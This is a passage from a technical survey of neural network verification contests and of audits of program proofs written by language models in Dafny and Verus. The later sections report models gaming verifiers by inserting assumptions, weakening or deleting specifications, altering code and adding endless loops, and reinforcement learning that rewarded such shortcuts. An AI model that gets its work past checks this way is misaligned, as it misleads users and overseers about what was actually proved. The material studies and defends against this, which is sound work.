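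Earlier contests allowed for rounding by letting a counterexample miss the specification by a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a claim can be true as written but false under the looser constraints. One tool can then correctly prove the claim while another submits an acceptable counterexample.

The 2023 results may contain such a case. On nn4sys, α,β-CROWN earned points for 194 proofs and NNV earned points for two counterexamples. The 2026 version of nn4sys has 194 problems. If the 2023 version also had 194, the organisers gave points for opposite answers to the same two problems.

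For 2026, they tightened the check:

1. The submitted input must satisfy the specification exactly, with no tolerance.
2. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software.
3. If the output also satisfies the specification exactly, the counterexample is "correct". It earns 10 points and refutes any rival proof.
4. If the output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is "correct with tolerance". It earns 10 points but can't be used against a rival proof.
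5. Anything else costs 150 points.

For example, a network might compute y = 1 − x for x between 0 and 0.99995, with a violation defined as y ≤ 0. The smallest possible output is 0.00005, so no violation exists. A tool that submits x = 0.99995 as a counterexample misses the threshold by 0.00005 and earns 10 points, and a tool that proves there is no violation also earns 10. Opposite answers can still both earn full marks, but the borderline counterexample no longer puts the correct proof at risk of a penalty. A tool that submits x = 1, just outside the permitted range, now loses 150 points.

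The new rule makes wrong accusations less likely, but it also lets some false proofs go unpenalised. Suppose a network's true output reaches −10⁻⁸, which is a violation, but rounding makes the organisers' run return 10⁻⁸. The counterexample then falls into the second class, and a verifier that claimed a proof keeps its points. Jia and Rinard's attacks worked with margins of about this size. The processor can also still vary, because the organisers run the check on the type of machine each team chose.

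### The errors of 2026

Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and eight appear in that year's table of incorrect results for the main track. The per-benchmark totals allow some deductions about what each tool got wrong. In the table below, a "violated" problem is one for which some tool supplied a counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Where | What the totals suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in SafeNLP | Mostly invalid counterexamples |
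| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | At least 58 on violated problems, of either kind |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP 54, malware 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 | Unclear, but the ACAS Xu problem was violated |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | Unclear |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | At least 2 invalid counterexamples |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation | Both on violated problems, so possibly false proofs |
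| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | On a violated problem, of either kind |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | Unclear |

ACT's results on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, show how these deductions work. Three tools solved all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. ACT earned points for 132 proofs and 46 counterexamples, so it earned none on one violated problem and seven problems that other tools had proved. At most one of its three penalties can be for the violated problem. At least two must therefore be for proved problems, where a tool can only lose points by claiming a violation that it can't demonstrate. The totals don't separately list counterexamples that were valid only within the tolerance, so this reasoning assumes there were few of them.

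The same method can't identify any of the 1,135 penalties as definitely a false proof. The organisers publish each tool's result files, so anyone could find out which penalties were for false proofs by looking up the verdict behind each one.

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. Its developer, David Shriver, blames the late bug mentioned earlier, which was in the code that prepares Agate's counterexamples. The results fit his explanation: Agate earned no points for a counterexample on any benchmark, and nearly all its penalties in the detailed ACAS Xu results were on violated problems.

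The bug can't explain all of Agate's penalties, though. Agate received 18 on the image-generation benchmark, 15 on a power-grid benchmark and one on nn4sys. α,β-CROWN proved all but 13 of the problems on the first benchmark, all but seven on the second and all of them on nn4sys. So at least 14 of Agate's penalties were for claiming violations on problems that α,β-CROWN proved. Unless those proofs are wrong, these violations do not exist, and fixing Agate's final output could not have produced valid counterexamples. Shriver also mentions that Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities, which might be part of the cause.

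SobolBox's two penalties look more like false proofs. It answered all 21 image-generation problems and earned points for nine proofs and ten counterexamples. Other tools found twelve violations, so SobolBox's two remaining answers were both on violated problems. It bases its UNSAT answers on samples, so it may well have missed two violations. It also earned points for one more proof than any other tool on this benchmark.

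ACT, which reported the 200 unrefuted transformer proofs described earlier, was also penalized on the distribution-shift benchmark. The benchmark has 64 true claims and eight violated ones. ACT proved all 64 true claims, found a counterexample to one violated claim, and received a penalty on each of the other seven. If it claimed proofs for those seven, it certified 71 of the 72 claims, which would cast doubt on its transformer results. If it instead gave faulty counterexamples, the penalties have no bearing on those results.

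The penalties changed the ranking. SafeNLP consists of 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences, including requests for medical advice. NeuralSAT solved 963 of them correctly, which would have earned it 89.2 points, but its 86 penalties reduced that to 0. It finished fourth overall with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" for those 86 problems, it would have beaten PyRAT by about one point.

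### How much a clean record proves

The verifier Vibecheck finished second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0. Its developers built it with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck earned points for 1,947 proofs in the main track and received no penalties, and neither did PyRAT, NNV, n2v or Bright.

A tool can lose points for a false proof only on a violated problem. Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples and returned SAT on those problems, so it could have made this mistake only on violated problems where its search failed. The totals show at least 22 problems for which α,β-CROWN found a counterexample and Vibecheck did not: 14 traffic sign problems, six from SoundnessBench and two from a malware benchmark. Vibecheck gave no answer to any of them.

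That is a good sign, but 22 is a small number. Even if these problems were a random sample of false claims, 22 results without a wrong proof would only show, with 95% confidence, that Vibecheck wrongly proves fewer than about 13% of such claims. The problems are not a random sample, and on some of them Vibecheck may have run out of time before it could make a mistake.

Vibecheck's agreement with α,β-CROWN is stronger evidence. Both tools solved all 1,346 problems in ACAS Xu, SafeNLP and LSNC-ReLU, with the same numbers of proofs and counterexamples in each benchmark. But the tools are not fully independent. Vibecheck optimises its bounds in the style of α-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, and both tools can call Gurobi.

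An unsound method can easily build up a good record, as SobolBox did in 2026. It earned points for 204 UNSAT answers, and other tools proved at least 203 of them. At most two of its UNSAT answers drew a penalty. About 99% of its UNSAT answers were right, well above the 93.75% needed for guessing UNSAT to gain points on average. On these benchmarks, a verifier whose proofs are worthless could return a few thousand verdicts without a penalty if it first searches well for counterexamples.

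### Two benchmarks made of learned certificates

Most VNN-COMP problems concern classifiers, but in two 2026 benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve, the task is to check whether a learned certificate for a control system meets its conditions. Each problem in these benchmarks encodes a complete control loop as a single network.

LSNC-ReLU tests a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor whose equations a small network approximates, as described earlier. The combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the time limits average less than 30 seconds. Few tools could handle it even so:

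| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

NeuralSAT's team entered it in every main-track benchmark, but it has no results here, which normally means it timed out on every problem. All 68 proofs therefore come from two tools that use the same style of bounds. Both tools also found all 12 counterexamples, so neither had a chance to prove a false claim in the contest.

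The 12 counterexamples don't show that anyone published a false certificate, because the designers choose the rings of states at random and some rings may lie outside the region the certificate was meant to cover.

The cersyve benchmark covers safety certificates for common control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to cover the whole bounded state space, whereas a robustness problem concerns only a small neighbourhood of one image. For every state, the verifier must prove that the certificate respects the safety constraints and that a system which starts in the certified safe set stays there, a property called forward invariance.

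A designer can combine the dynamics, the controller and the certificate into one network. In a small example of this, the state is a number x between −2 and 2, and the certificate B(x) = |x| − 1 marks a state as safe when B(x) ≤ 0.

1. The controller computes the command u = −1.5x.
2. The dynamics add the command to the state, so the next state is x + u = −0.5x. A side connection carries x past the controller, because the dynamics need the state as well as the command.
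3. The certificate runs twice, once on x and once on the next state. It can be a small network, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
4. The combined network has two outputs: y₁ = |x| − 1 for the current state and y₂ = 0.5|x| − 1 for the next one.

A violation of forward invariance is an input with y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ > 0, where a safe state leads to an unsafe one. This would require both |x| ≤ 1 and |x| > 2, so the verifier should return UNSAT. If the controller had the wrong sign and computed u = 1.5x, the next state would be 2.5x. The input x = 0.5 would then give y₁ = −0.5 and y₂ = 0.25, so the verifier should return SAT.

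Each certificate in cersyve comes in two versions, one after initial training and one after further tuning. The 2026 contest used 12 networks with one problem each, and six were valid and six violated. That is the split one would expect if tuning had repaired every certificate, but Ladner and colleagues don't report which versions passed.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
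| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PyRAT, CORA | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| ACT | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| SobolBox, SuperSimple, n2v | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 6 |

SobolBox's unsound UNSAT answers did no harm here, because it earned no points for proofs and received no penalties. The organisers checked its six counterexamples, so these are as trustworthy as any other tool's.

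The penalty for nnenum is the most interesting entry because it may mean that nnenum accepted an unsound learned certificate, by claiming a proof for one of the six violated networks. The totals also fit a bad counterexample, in which case nnenum only failed to demonstrate a violation. nnenum's developers did not list cersyve among the benchmarks they had entered. The cersyve networks contain residual connections, which are side connections like the one in the example, and the developers had added only partial support for them that year.

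Three strong tools each produced six proofs, which is good evidence that the six certificates meet the stated conditions. The contest results don't include the size of any certified set, so the proofs don't show how much each certificate achieves.

Comparing the tools' verdicts also can't expose a mistake in the folding, because the designers do it once and every tool uses the result. Suppose the folding script in the example subtracted the command instead of adding it. The faulty controller u = 1.5x would then appear to send x to −0.5x, and every sound verifier would prove it safe. The real system would still go from 0.5 to 1.25 in one step and leave the safe set.

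## Audits of proofs written by language models

In the pipelines described so far, the learner supplied only the certificate. A language model asked to prove a program correct often returns a whole file containing the program, the claim and the proof. It can therefore get the file accepted by changing the program or the claim, even when the verifier checks the file correctly.

The evidence comes from researchers who inspected accepted files or compared them with the original files. A single comparison can prove that an accepted proof is invalid. The evidence seldom shows how often this happens, because most of these researchers wanted to filter out bad proofs rather than count them.

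### How Dafny and Verus check a file

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, programmers write the claim next to the code. A `requires` clause gives the precondition, which must hold when a function starts, and an `ensures` clause gives the postcondition, which must hold when it returns. Loops usually need invariants, and harder proofs need intermediate assertions. These annotations guide the proof and have no effect when the program runs.

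Dafny translates the file into an intermediate language, Boogie, which produces logical conditions for the solver Z3 (*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, 2025). Verus also relies on Z3. If Z3 confirms every condition, the verifier reports success.

This made-up Dafny method is supposed to double a number:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (y: int)
  requires n >= 0
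  ensures y == 2 * n
{
  var x := n;
  y := 0;
  while x > 0
    invariant x >= 0
  {
    x := x - 1;
    y := y + 1;
  }
}
```

The last line of the loop should add 2 but doesn't, so the method returns 3 when n is 3, and Dafny rejects it. Dafny would accept it after any one of three edits, although the second and third also need a harmless extra invariant about y.

| Edit | Line that voids the claim | What Dafny has proved |
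|---|---|---|
| Insert an assumption after the loop | `assume y == 2 * n;` | If the result is 2n, it is 2n |
| Weaken the specification | `ensures y >= 0` | The result is not negative |
| Alter the code | `y := y + 2;` | A different program doubles n |

The first two edits leave the bug in place. The third fixes it, which is useful if the task is to write a correct program. It doesn't help if the task is to verify a program already in use, because that program still returns 3.

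Dafny can't detect the second or third edit because it isn't given the original file. The edited file contains an ordinary program and claim, with a valid proof. An inserted assumption is easier to catch because the verifier tracks which statements it accepted without proof.

### Inserted assumptions

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline in which language models write Rust programs with Verus proofs as training data. Its developers found that fine-tuned models, especially small ones, often got Verus to report success without a full proof.

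One example is a function that checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold t. It loops through the list, returns false if it finds a number that is t or greater, and otherwise returns true. The postcondition requires it to return true exactly when every number is below t. After the loop, the language model inserted an assumption that every number is below t, which voids the proof because the verifier, Verus, needed to prove that fact at that point.

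The function is correct, but its proof assumes a fact that Verus could have derived from a missing loop invariant, "every number before position i is below t". With that assumption, Verus would also have accepted a version that skipped the first number or had no loop at all.

VeruSyn's checker looks for five markers of unproved statements: `assume`, `admit`, `assert(false)`, `external_body` and `axiom`. For example, `external_body` makes Verus trust a function's stated conditions without examining its code. `assert(false)` is more a warning sign than an assumption. Verus normally has to prove an assertion, and it can prove this one only where the known facts contradict each other or the program can never reach that line.

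The checker rejects a file only if the model has added markers that the original lacked. Without that comparison it would raise many false alarms, since real projects often make legitimate assumptions about code they can't verify, such as an outside library. A keyword filter can also miss assumptions, because it matches words without analysing their logical effect and its list may be incomplete. Having the verifier itself reject unproved statements is safer. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues note in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that proof checkers can reject `assume(false)` and `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

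People also insert assumptions. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) verified doubly linked lists, in which each element records both its neighbours. These lists are difficult to verify because changing one link can affect facts about the whole list. Their first version, written by hand, contained nine `assume` statements and three axiomatic lemmas, which have no proof. All nine assumptions concerned whether every element could still be reached after the list changed. One lemma stated that deleting an element makes the list one element shorter.

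They then used the language model Claude to attempt a fuller proof covering all eight operations on the list. The number of assumptions started at 75 and fell by 17, then 44, then 3, leaving 11. Verus's final tally was 45 verified and 0 errors. Verus doesn't count the 11 assumptions as errors, so anyone who reads only the tally would think the proof was complete.

Antoneac and colleagues turned what they had learned into written instructions for AI agents and reported six runs:

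| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array-based | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8, first run | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.8, second run | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Array-based | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 |

The axioms in the last two runs cover most or all of the operations that change the list, although these runs look as good as the Claude 4.8 runs when judged by `assume` statements alone. Antoneac and colleagues acknowledge that, for the standard library's list, a proof that relies on such axioms can't expose bugs in the implementation. The number of axioms can also be misleading. The fourth run has only one, but it covers the function that links two elements together, the most important step in building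 a list.

The first Claude 4.8 run used no assumptions or axioms, but its postconditions hardly constrain the order of the elements, so an auditor has to read the claim as well as count the unproved statements. Six runs with different prompts and models are too few to show how often any one model leaves gaps.

### When an assumption is safe

LEMUR and Quokka, the two program-verification systems described earlier, use assumptions routinely and are still sound. In LEMUR, Wu and colleagues define an assumption as a change to the program. If execution reaches the assumption and it is true, the program continues as usual. If it is false, that execution ends there. To prove a claim p with the help of a candidate invariant q, the verifier has to answer two queries:

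1. Does p hold in the program with q assumed?
2. Does q hold in the original program, with nothing assumed?

If the answer to both is yes, p holds in the original program. The second answer means that q is never false, so the assumption of q never ends an execution early. The program therefore behaves the same with or without the assumption, and the first answer also applies to the original program.

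LEMUR runs the queries in order. Once it has shown that p follows from q, it removes the assumption and makes q the next goal. Proving q may require another assumption, which then becomes a goal too, and LEMUR normally reports success only after proving the last goal without any assumptions. Wei and colleagues apply the same rule in Quokka.

A pipeline that skips the second query can prove false claims about Wu and colleagues' running example, the loop that keeps adding 4 to x. Suppose the model proposes that x leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and the pipeline assumes this at the top of the loop. This assumption is false on the first pass, when x is 0, so the execution ends before reaching the claim being verified. The verifier can then prove the true claim that x never equals 30, but also the false claim that x never equals 8, even though x is 8 after two passes.

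The threshold function has the same gap. Verus checked the function using the assumed condition but did not check the condition itself, because `assume` does not require a proof. If `assume` were changed to `assert`, Verus would have to prove the condition before using it, and verification would fail until someone supplied the missing invariant.

One of LEMUR's rules can use q to prove p without proving q itself. If p holds when q is assumed and also when "not q" is assumed, the two cases may cover every execution. Wu and colleagues allow the rule only if q is stable, meaning that within any one execution q is either true every time the program reaches the line q describes or false every time.

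The loop shows why stability matters. Let q be "x leaves remainder 4 when divided by 8", checked at the top of each pass, and let the claim again be that x never equals 8. If q is assumed, execution ends on the first pass, where x is 0. If "not q" is assumed, the first pass completes and raises x to 4, but execution ends at the start of the second. Because x never reaches 8 in either version, the verifier proves the claim in both, although the claim is false in the original program.

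### Weakened specifications

Changes to the specification were the most common form of cheating that VeruSyn's developers saw. In one example, the postconditions were that the set of whole numbers from 0 up to some bound is finite and that its size equals the bound. The developers say the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned both postconditions into preconditions, so the proof assumed what it was supposed to establish. The listing printed with this description still contains an `ensures` clause, so it doesn't show the edit clearly.

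In a complete project, this edit would probably cause errors elsewhere, because Verus checks that every caller meets a function's preconditions, and callers would now have to prove that the set is finite. In a standalone exercise, nothing calls the function, so no error appears.

VeruSyn catches such edits by comparing specifications with a tree hash:

1. A parser turns the original file and the model's file into syntax trees.
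2. The checker computes a short code, or hash, for each piece of text at the ends of the tree. It then combines these codes upwards, so that a change anywhere in a specification changes the code for the whole.
3. For every function in the original, the checker looks for a function with the same name in the model's file and compares the codes of their specifications. It rejects the file if a function is missing or the codes differ.

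This check is strict enough to reject a model that rewrote a > 0 as 0 < a, although the two are equivalent. For training data, such a false alarm only means discarding one example.

A specification also depends on the definitions it uses. In the paper's example from IronKV, a verified storage system, one postcondition requires a list to remain "valid", which a separate function defines as sorted and free of duplicates. If that definition were changed to "true", the postcondition would be much weaker, though its text would stay the same. The comparison therefore has to include definitions, and it is unclear from the printed algorithm whether it does.

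Bursuc and colleagues reduce the problem by not letting the model edit the specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The model fills marked gaps in a template, and a script checks the new text for known ways to bypass the proof checker before inserting it. They also prepared for a trick that would hide the specification from the verifier, but no model tried it.

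They then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source and found no cheating that the script had missed. The sample had at most about 125 files, so by the 3/N rule described earlier, the rate of missed cheating could still be as high as roughly 2.4%. This figure is only a rough guide because the sample gave every data source equal weight.

The specifications were a larger problem. Roughly 9% of the successes had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from another language. So in about a quarter of the successes, the model had proved something other than the intended claim. Bursuc and colleagues call these valid tasks that differ from the ones they meant to set, but a user who wanted the original claim would still have no proof of it.

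### Training on weak specifications

A weak specification does more damage when a model trains on the verifier's output. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model for writing Dafny code that verified and gave partial credit for code that only compiled. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

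Tan then examined the model's answers to the five held-out problems that the training run had logged. One task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. Another was to find the remaining area of a farm, but its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called that function. The model had not tampered with either file, and its proofs were valid, but the specifications didn't require it to solve the intended problems.

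Five problems are enough to prove that the reward was misleading, but not to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger set of tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. In a new run on these tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. We would expect a lower reward if shortcuts had inflated the first result, but the difference doesn't measure their effect, because the filter also removed trivial tasks and the new run used a wider range of problems and a different answer format.

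In a later experiment, Tan added a penalty of 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing verification. Code that failed to compile scored 0, so cheating now scored lower than failing. With up to four attempts per problem, a larger model solved 5.4% of held-out problems before training and 31.1% after. The penalty covered only tampering, so a model could still earn the full reward by exploiting a weak specification that had passed the filter.

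The incentive is stronger when the model writes the specification itself. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that an empty specification that verifies can score higher than a meaningful one that fails, so training may push the model towards empty ones. It therefore gives no reward for `ensures true` or for the contradictory precondition `requires false`. It also gives no reward if the model adds `assume` statements or changes the program.

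These rules catch only the most obvious cases. In the doubling example, `ensures y >= 0` contains neither pattern and still allows almost any answer. Testing the specification on known right and wrong results is a better check, though still not a proof. For n = 3, a useful specification accepts 6 and rejects 7, while `y >= 0` accepts both.

VeruSyn has a related limitation. In self-synthesis, its main method, the model writes a program with its specification and then a second version with a proof added. Comparing the two versions can show that the specification stayed the same, but not that it was worth proving.

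### Altered code

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model changed the program instead of the claim. The model was asked to add invariants to a loop that rearranges an array X around a value p. The original code set b to a + 1 before the loop. The model added the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n, but it also set b to a instead, which voids the claim.

The change makes the invariant easier to establish. If the verifier can't rule out that a equals n, starting b at a + 1 could put b above n and break the invariant before the first pass. Starting b at a avoids this.

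The two versions can behave differently. Each time the loop finds an element no larger than p at position b, it swaps that element with the one at position a and adds 1 to a. For the array [3, 7] with a = 0, n = 2 and p = 5, the original checks only the 7 and leaves a at 0, while the altered loop also checks the 3 and raises a to 1. If earlier code guarantees that the element at position a exceeds p, both versions rearrange the array in the same way. Even then, someone would need to prove that they are equivalent before applying the altered version's proof to the original.

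This kind of change is possible because the model rewrites the whole program. Banerjee and colleagues explain that they allow this because it is hard to generate annotations separately when a program has several loops or nested ones. Their diff checker then uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations from the model's file and requires what remains to be identical to the original program.

They argue that earlier checkers missed some cases and that cheating inflated earlier scores, but they don't report how many altered programs their own checker rejected, so its effect on false successes is unknown. They did measure its effect on unfair failures. DafnyBench, a collection of 782 verification tasks, had been built by stripping annotations from working programs with cruder methods, which left 70 programs that didn't compile and that no annotation could have made verify. Repairing them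 with the diff checker raised the share of tasks solved by 3.58 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 28 and 31 programs.

VeruSyn's developers found another harmful change to code, in which the model inserted an endless loop just before the final line of a function that was supposed to return the running maximum of a list. As in the earlier example of an endless loop, the postcondition holds because the function never returns. Verus has since begun to require a `decreases` clause on every loop. The clause names a quantity that shrinks with each pass, which proves that the loop ends.

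The specification check would not have caught the endless loop, because the specification stayed the same. The paper's three anti-cheating policies cover specifications, assumptions and endless loops, but none compares the rest of the code with the original. This omission matters less for training data than for verifying a given program, because if a model changes a program and then proves the new version without cheating, the result is still a correct example of a verified program.

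### What the published counts leave out

The VeruSyn paper reports how many programs remained after each stage, in millions:

| Stage | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 8.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 |
| After removing duplicates | 5.8 | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Verified | 1.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Verified with a newer version of Verus | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

These figures don't give a rate of cheating. The drop from 14.7 million to 7.7 million combines the proofs that Verus rejected with those that the cheat checker removed. The last step removed another 0.8 million, but the newer Verus had changed in several ways, and some programs that didn't cheat may have been removed only because they lacked an adequate `decreases` clause.

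The share of distinct programs that verified rose from 22% in the first round to 72% in the second. The rise could reflect a better model or, in principle, a form of cheating that the checker missed, because the second model trained on the accepted output of the first. The developers warn that without their filter a model cheats more and more as training continues, and any form of cheating that got through would also become more common.

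Repeated attempts increase the risk further. To evaluate their final model, the developers sampled up to 600 proofs for each task and counted the task as solved if Verus accepted any of them. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* justifies this by stating that Verus identifies correct proofs without false positives, which is true only if the cheat checker never misses anything. If a model can't solve a task without cheating, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past both the checker and Verus, the chance of a false success after 600 attempts is about 45%.

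### Cheating or error

Several of these papers call the behaviour cheating, and some of the examples do look deliberate. A model is unlikely to accidentally insert an assumption that exactly matches the postcondition. But changing `a + 1` to `a` could easily be a copying mistake.

The verifier's acceptance of a file doesn't show whether a change was deliberate or a mistake, and it can make mistakes look deliberate. Suppose a model rewrites 10,000 programs that can't be verified as they stand, and makes a random slip in 100 of them. If 5 of those slips happen to make the claim provable, the verifier accepts those 5 files and rejects the other 9,995. Every accepted file then contains a change that helped the proof, even though the slips were random.

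If a random slip earns a reward during training, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, so a mistake can develop into a consistent strategy. The answers Tan logged became shorter and more alike as training went on, which fits a model settling on a few reliable shortcuts. This pattern is evidence about what the training rewarded, and it could arise without the model intending to deceive anyone.

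Comparing tasks of different difficulty would give better evidence for telling copying mistakes from shortcuts. Copying mistakes should be about as common in programs that are easy to verify as in hard ones of similar length, while shortcuts should be concentrated in the hard ones. To make the comparison, researchers would have to keep and examine the rejected files as well as the accepted ones.

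Whether the change was disclosed also matters. Antoneac and colleagues listed their nine assumptions and described what each group covered, so readers know what remains unproved. They also require an agent that finds a real bug to report it with a counterexample, and forbid the agent to weaken the specification to hide it. An undisclosed assumption leaves the same gap in the proof, but users have no reason to look for it.

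## Independent re-checking of accepted results

After a verifier accepts a certificate, someone can recheck the result with a different program, method or kind of arithmetic. If the two checks contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the result relies less on any single program, but how much less depends on what the checks have in common.

### Why a proof needs a record

A violation is easy to re-check because the solver returns an input, and anyone can run the system on it. In LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues apply the same kind of check to their language model. When the model reports that a condition is false, it must give a counterexample with exact fractions as coordinates, and a separate program evaluates the condition there. If the evaluation doesn't confirm the violation, the model must keep looking for a proof.

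An UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample to test, and running the same search again would repeat any mistake in it. But the verifier can record why it ruled out each case, and a much smaller program can then check those reasons. This check needs only simple arithmetic, even if the search took hours.

The neural network verification competition doesn't require such records. The rules that Ladner and colleagues describe set formats for networks, specifications and counterexamples, but not for proofs.

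### A record small enough to check by hand

For example, a network might have a single ReLU, y = max(0, x), where x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim might be that y ≤ 1. Many solvers use "at least" constraints rather than "greater than" constraints, so the encoding might describe a violation as y ≥ 1.1.

The verifier splits on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, then y = x, and if x ≤ 0, then y = 0. Each case now contains only linear constraints, and the record gives a multiplier for each constraint it uses:

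| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier if x ≥ 0 | Multiplier if x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 1.1 | Violation | 1 | 1 |
| −x ≥ −1 | Input range | 1 | 0 |
| x − y = 0 | ReLU on | 1 | – |
| −y = 0 | ReLU off | – | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **0 ≥ 0.1** | **0 ≥ 1.1** |

Both sums are false, so neither case contains a violation. Multipliers like these form a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that they exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

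At each leaf, meaning a case that the verifier didn't split any further, the checker does the following:

1. It confirms that every constraint comes from the original problem or from a split that led to this leaf.
2. It confirms that no inequality has a negative multiplier, which would reverse its direction. An equation can have a multiplier of either sign.
3. It multiplies the constraints and adds them up.
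4. It confirms that all the variables cancel and that the remaining statement about numbers is false.

The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input. A record containing only the case x ≤ 0 would appear to prove that y is never above 0, although y is 1 when x is 1.

A false claim can't pass these checks, whatever multipliers the verifier supplies. Suppose the claim is y ≤ 0.5, with a violation encoded as y ≥ 0.6. The point x = y = 0.8 satisfies every constraint in the case x ≥ 0, so it also satisfies any permitted sum of them, which therefore can't be a contradiction. The multipliers in the table now give 0 ≥ −0.4, which is true, so the checker rejects the leaf.

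The example contains an encoding error. Ruling out y ≥ 1.1 proves only that y < 1.1, which is weaker than the claim that y ≤ 1. The error is easy to fix here, because replacing 1.1 with 1 + t gives 0 ≥ t in the first case and 0 ≥ 1 + t in the second, and both are false for every positive t. But the checker could not have detected the error, because its input includes only the encoded problem, not the original claim.

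### Proof trees from Marabou

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of record for neural networks in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They knew of no earlier verifier that produced proofs for its UNSAT answers. They added the method to Marabou, which then solved the linear part of each case with the Simplex algorithm and split on whether a ReLU was on or off. The record is a tree with the same shape as the search, with a split at each branching point and a contradiction at each leaf.

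Their example is a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁);
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂);
- the output y equals f₂.

The input x₁ lies between 2 and 3, and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof tree has three leaves:

- **First ReLU off.** This requires b₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- **First ReLU on, second off.** This requires f₂ = 0, but y = f₂ and y is at least 0.25.
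- **Both on.** This requires b₂ ≥ 0. Combining three of the equations gives b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which is at most −4 + 2 = −2.

For the last leaf, the record stores the vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), with one multiplier for each equation. It doesn't need multipliers for the bounds on the variables, because once the checker has combined the equations, the sign of each variable's coefficient determines whether to use the upper or lower bound.

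Isac and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. It produced proofs in almost all cases and added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem.

A single leaf without a valid contradiction leaves the whole claim unproved, even if almost all the others pass. But a failed leaf doesn't prove a violation, because rounding may have made the vector invalid even though the case is empty. A slower solver with exact arithmetic could examine that leaf alone.

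Records can also become very large, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Twenty undecided ReLUs can produce up to about a million leaves. If the problem has 1,000 equations, each leaf may need 1,000 multipliers, or about 8 kilobytes. The whole record could then take 8 gigabytes before compression.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for shorter records, partly by using lemmas, facts that the verifier proves once and reuses. One of its examples uses the same equation, b₂ = −2f₁. Since f₁ is the output of a ReLU, it can't be negative, so b₂ is at most 0. This forces f₂ to be 0, and y can't reach 0.25. The proof needs no splits, so its tree has one node instead of five.

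The shorter proof requires the checker to implement one more rule: if the input to a ReLU is at most 0, so is its output. Each such rule makes the checker larger, and a mistake in any of them could cause it to accept an invalid proof.

The 2022 method by Isac and colleagues covers ReLUs and other piecewise-linear functions. They left curved functions such as the sigmoid and tanh for future work, so the method's records could not support a Lyapunov check that contains sines and cosines.

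This restriction probably also explains why the method did not prevent Marabou's unsound transformer results in 2023, since softmax and products of internal values are not piecewise linear. A pipeline that accepted UNSAT answers only if they came with a checked record would have had to treat all 200 results as unknown.

### Checking the checker

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's own proof checker is part of the verifier, is written in C++, and uses floating-point arithmetic. It might therefore share faulty code with the rest of the verifier, and rounding can make its calculations wrong.

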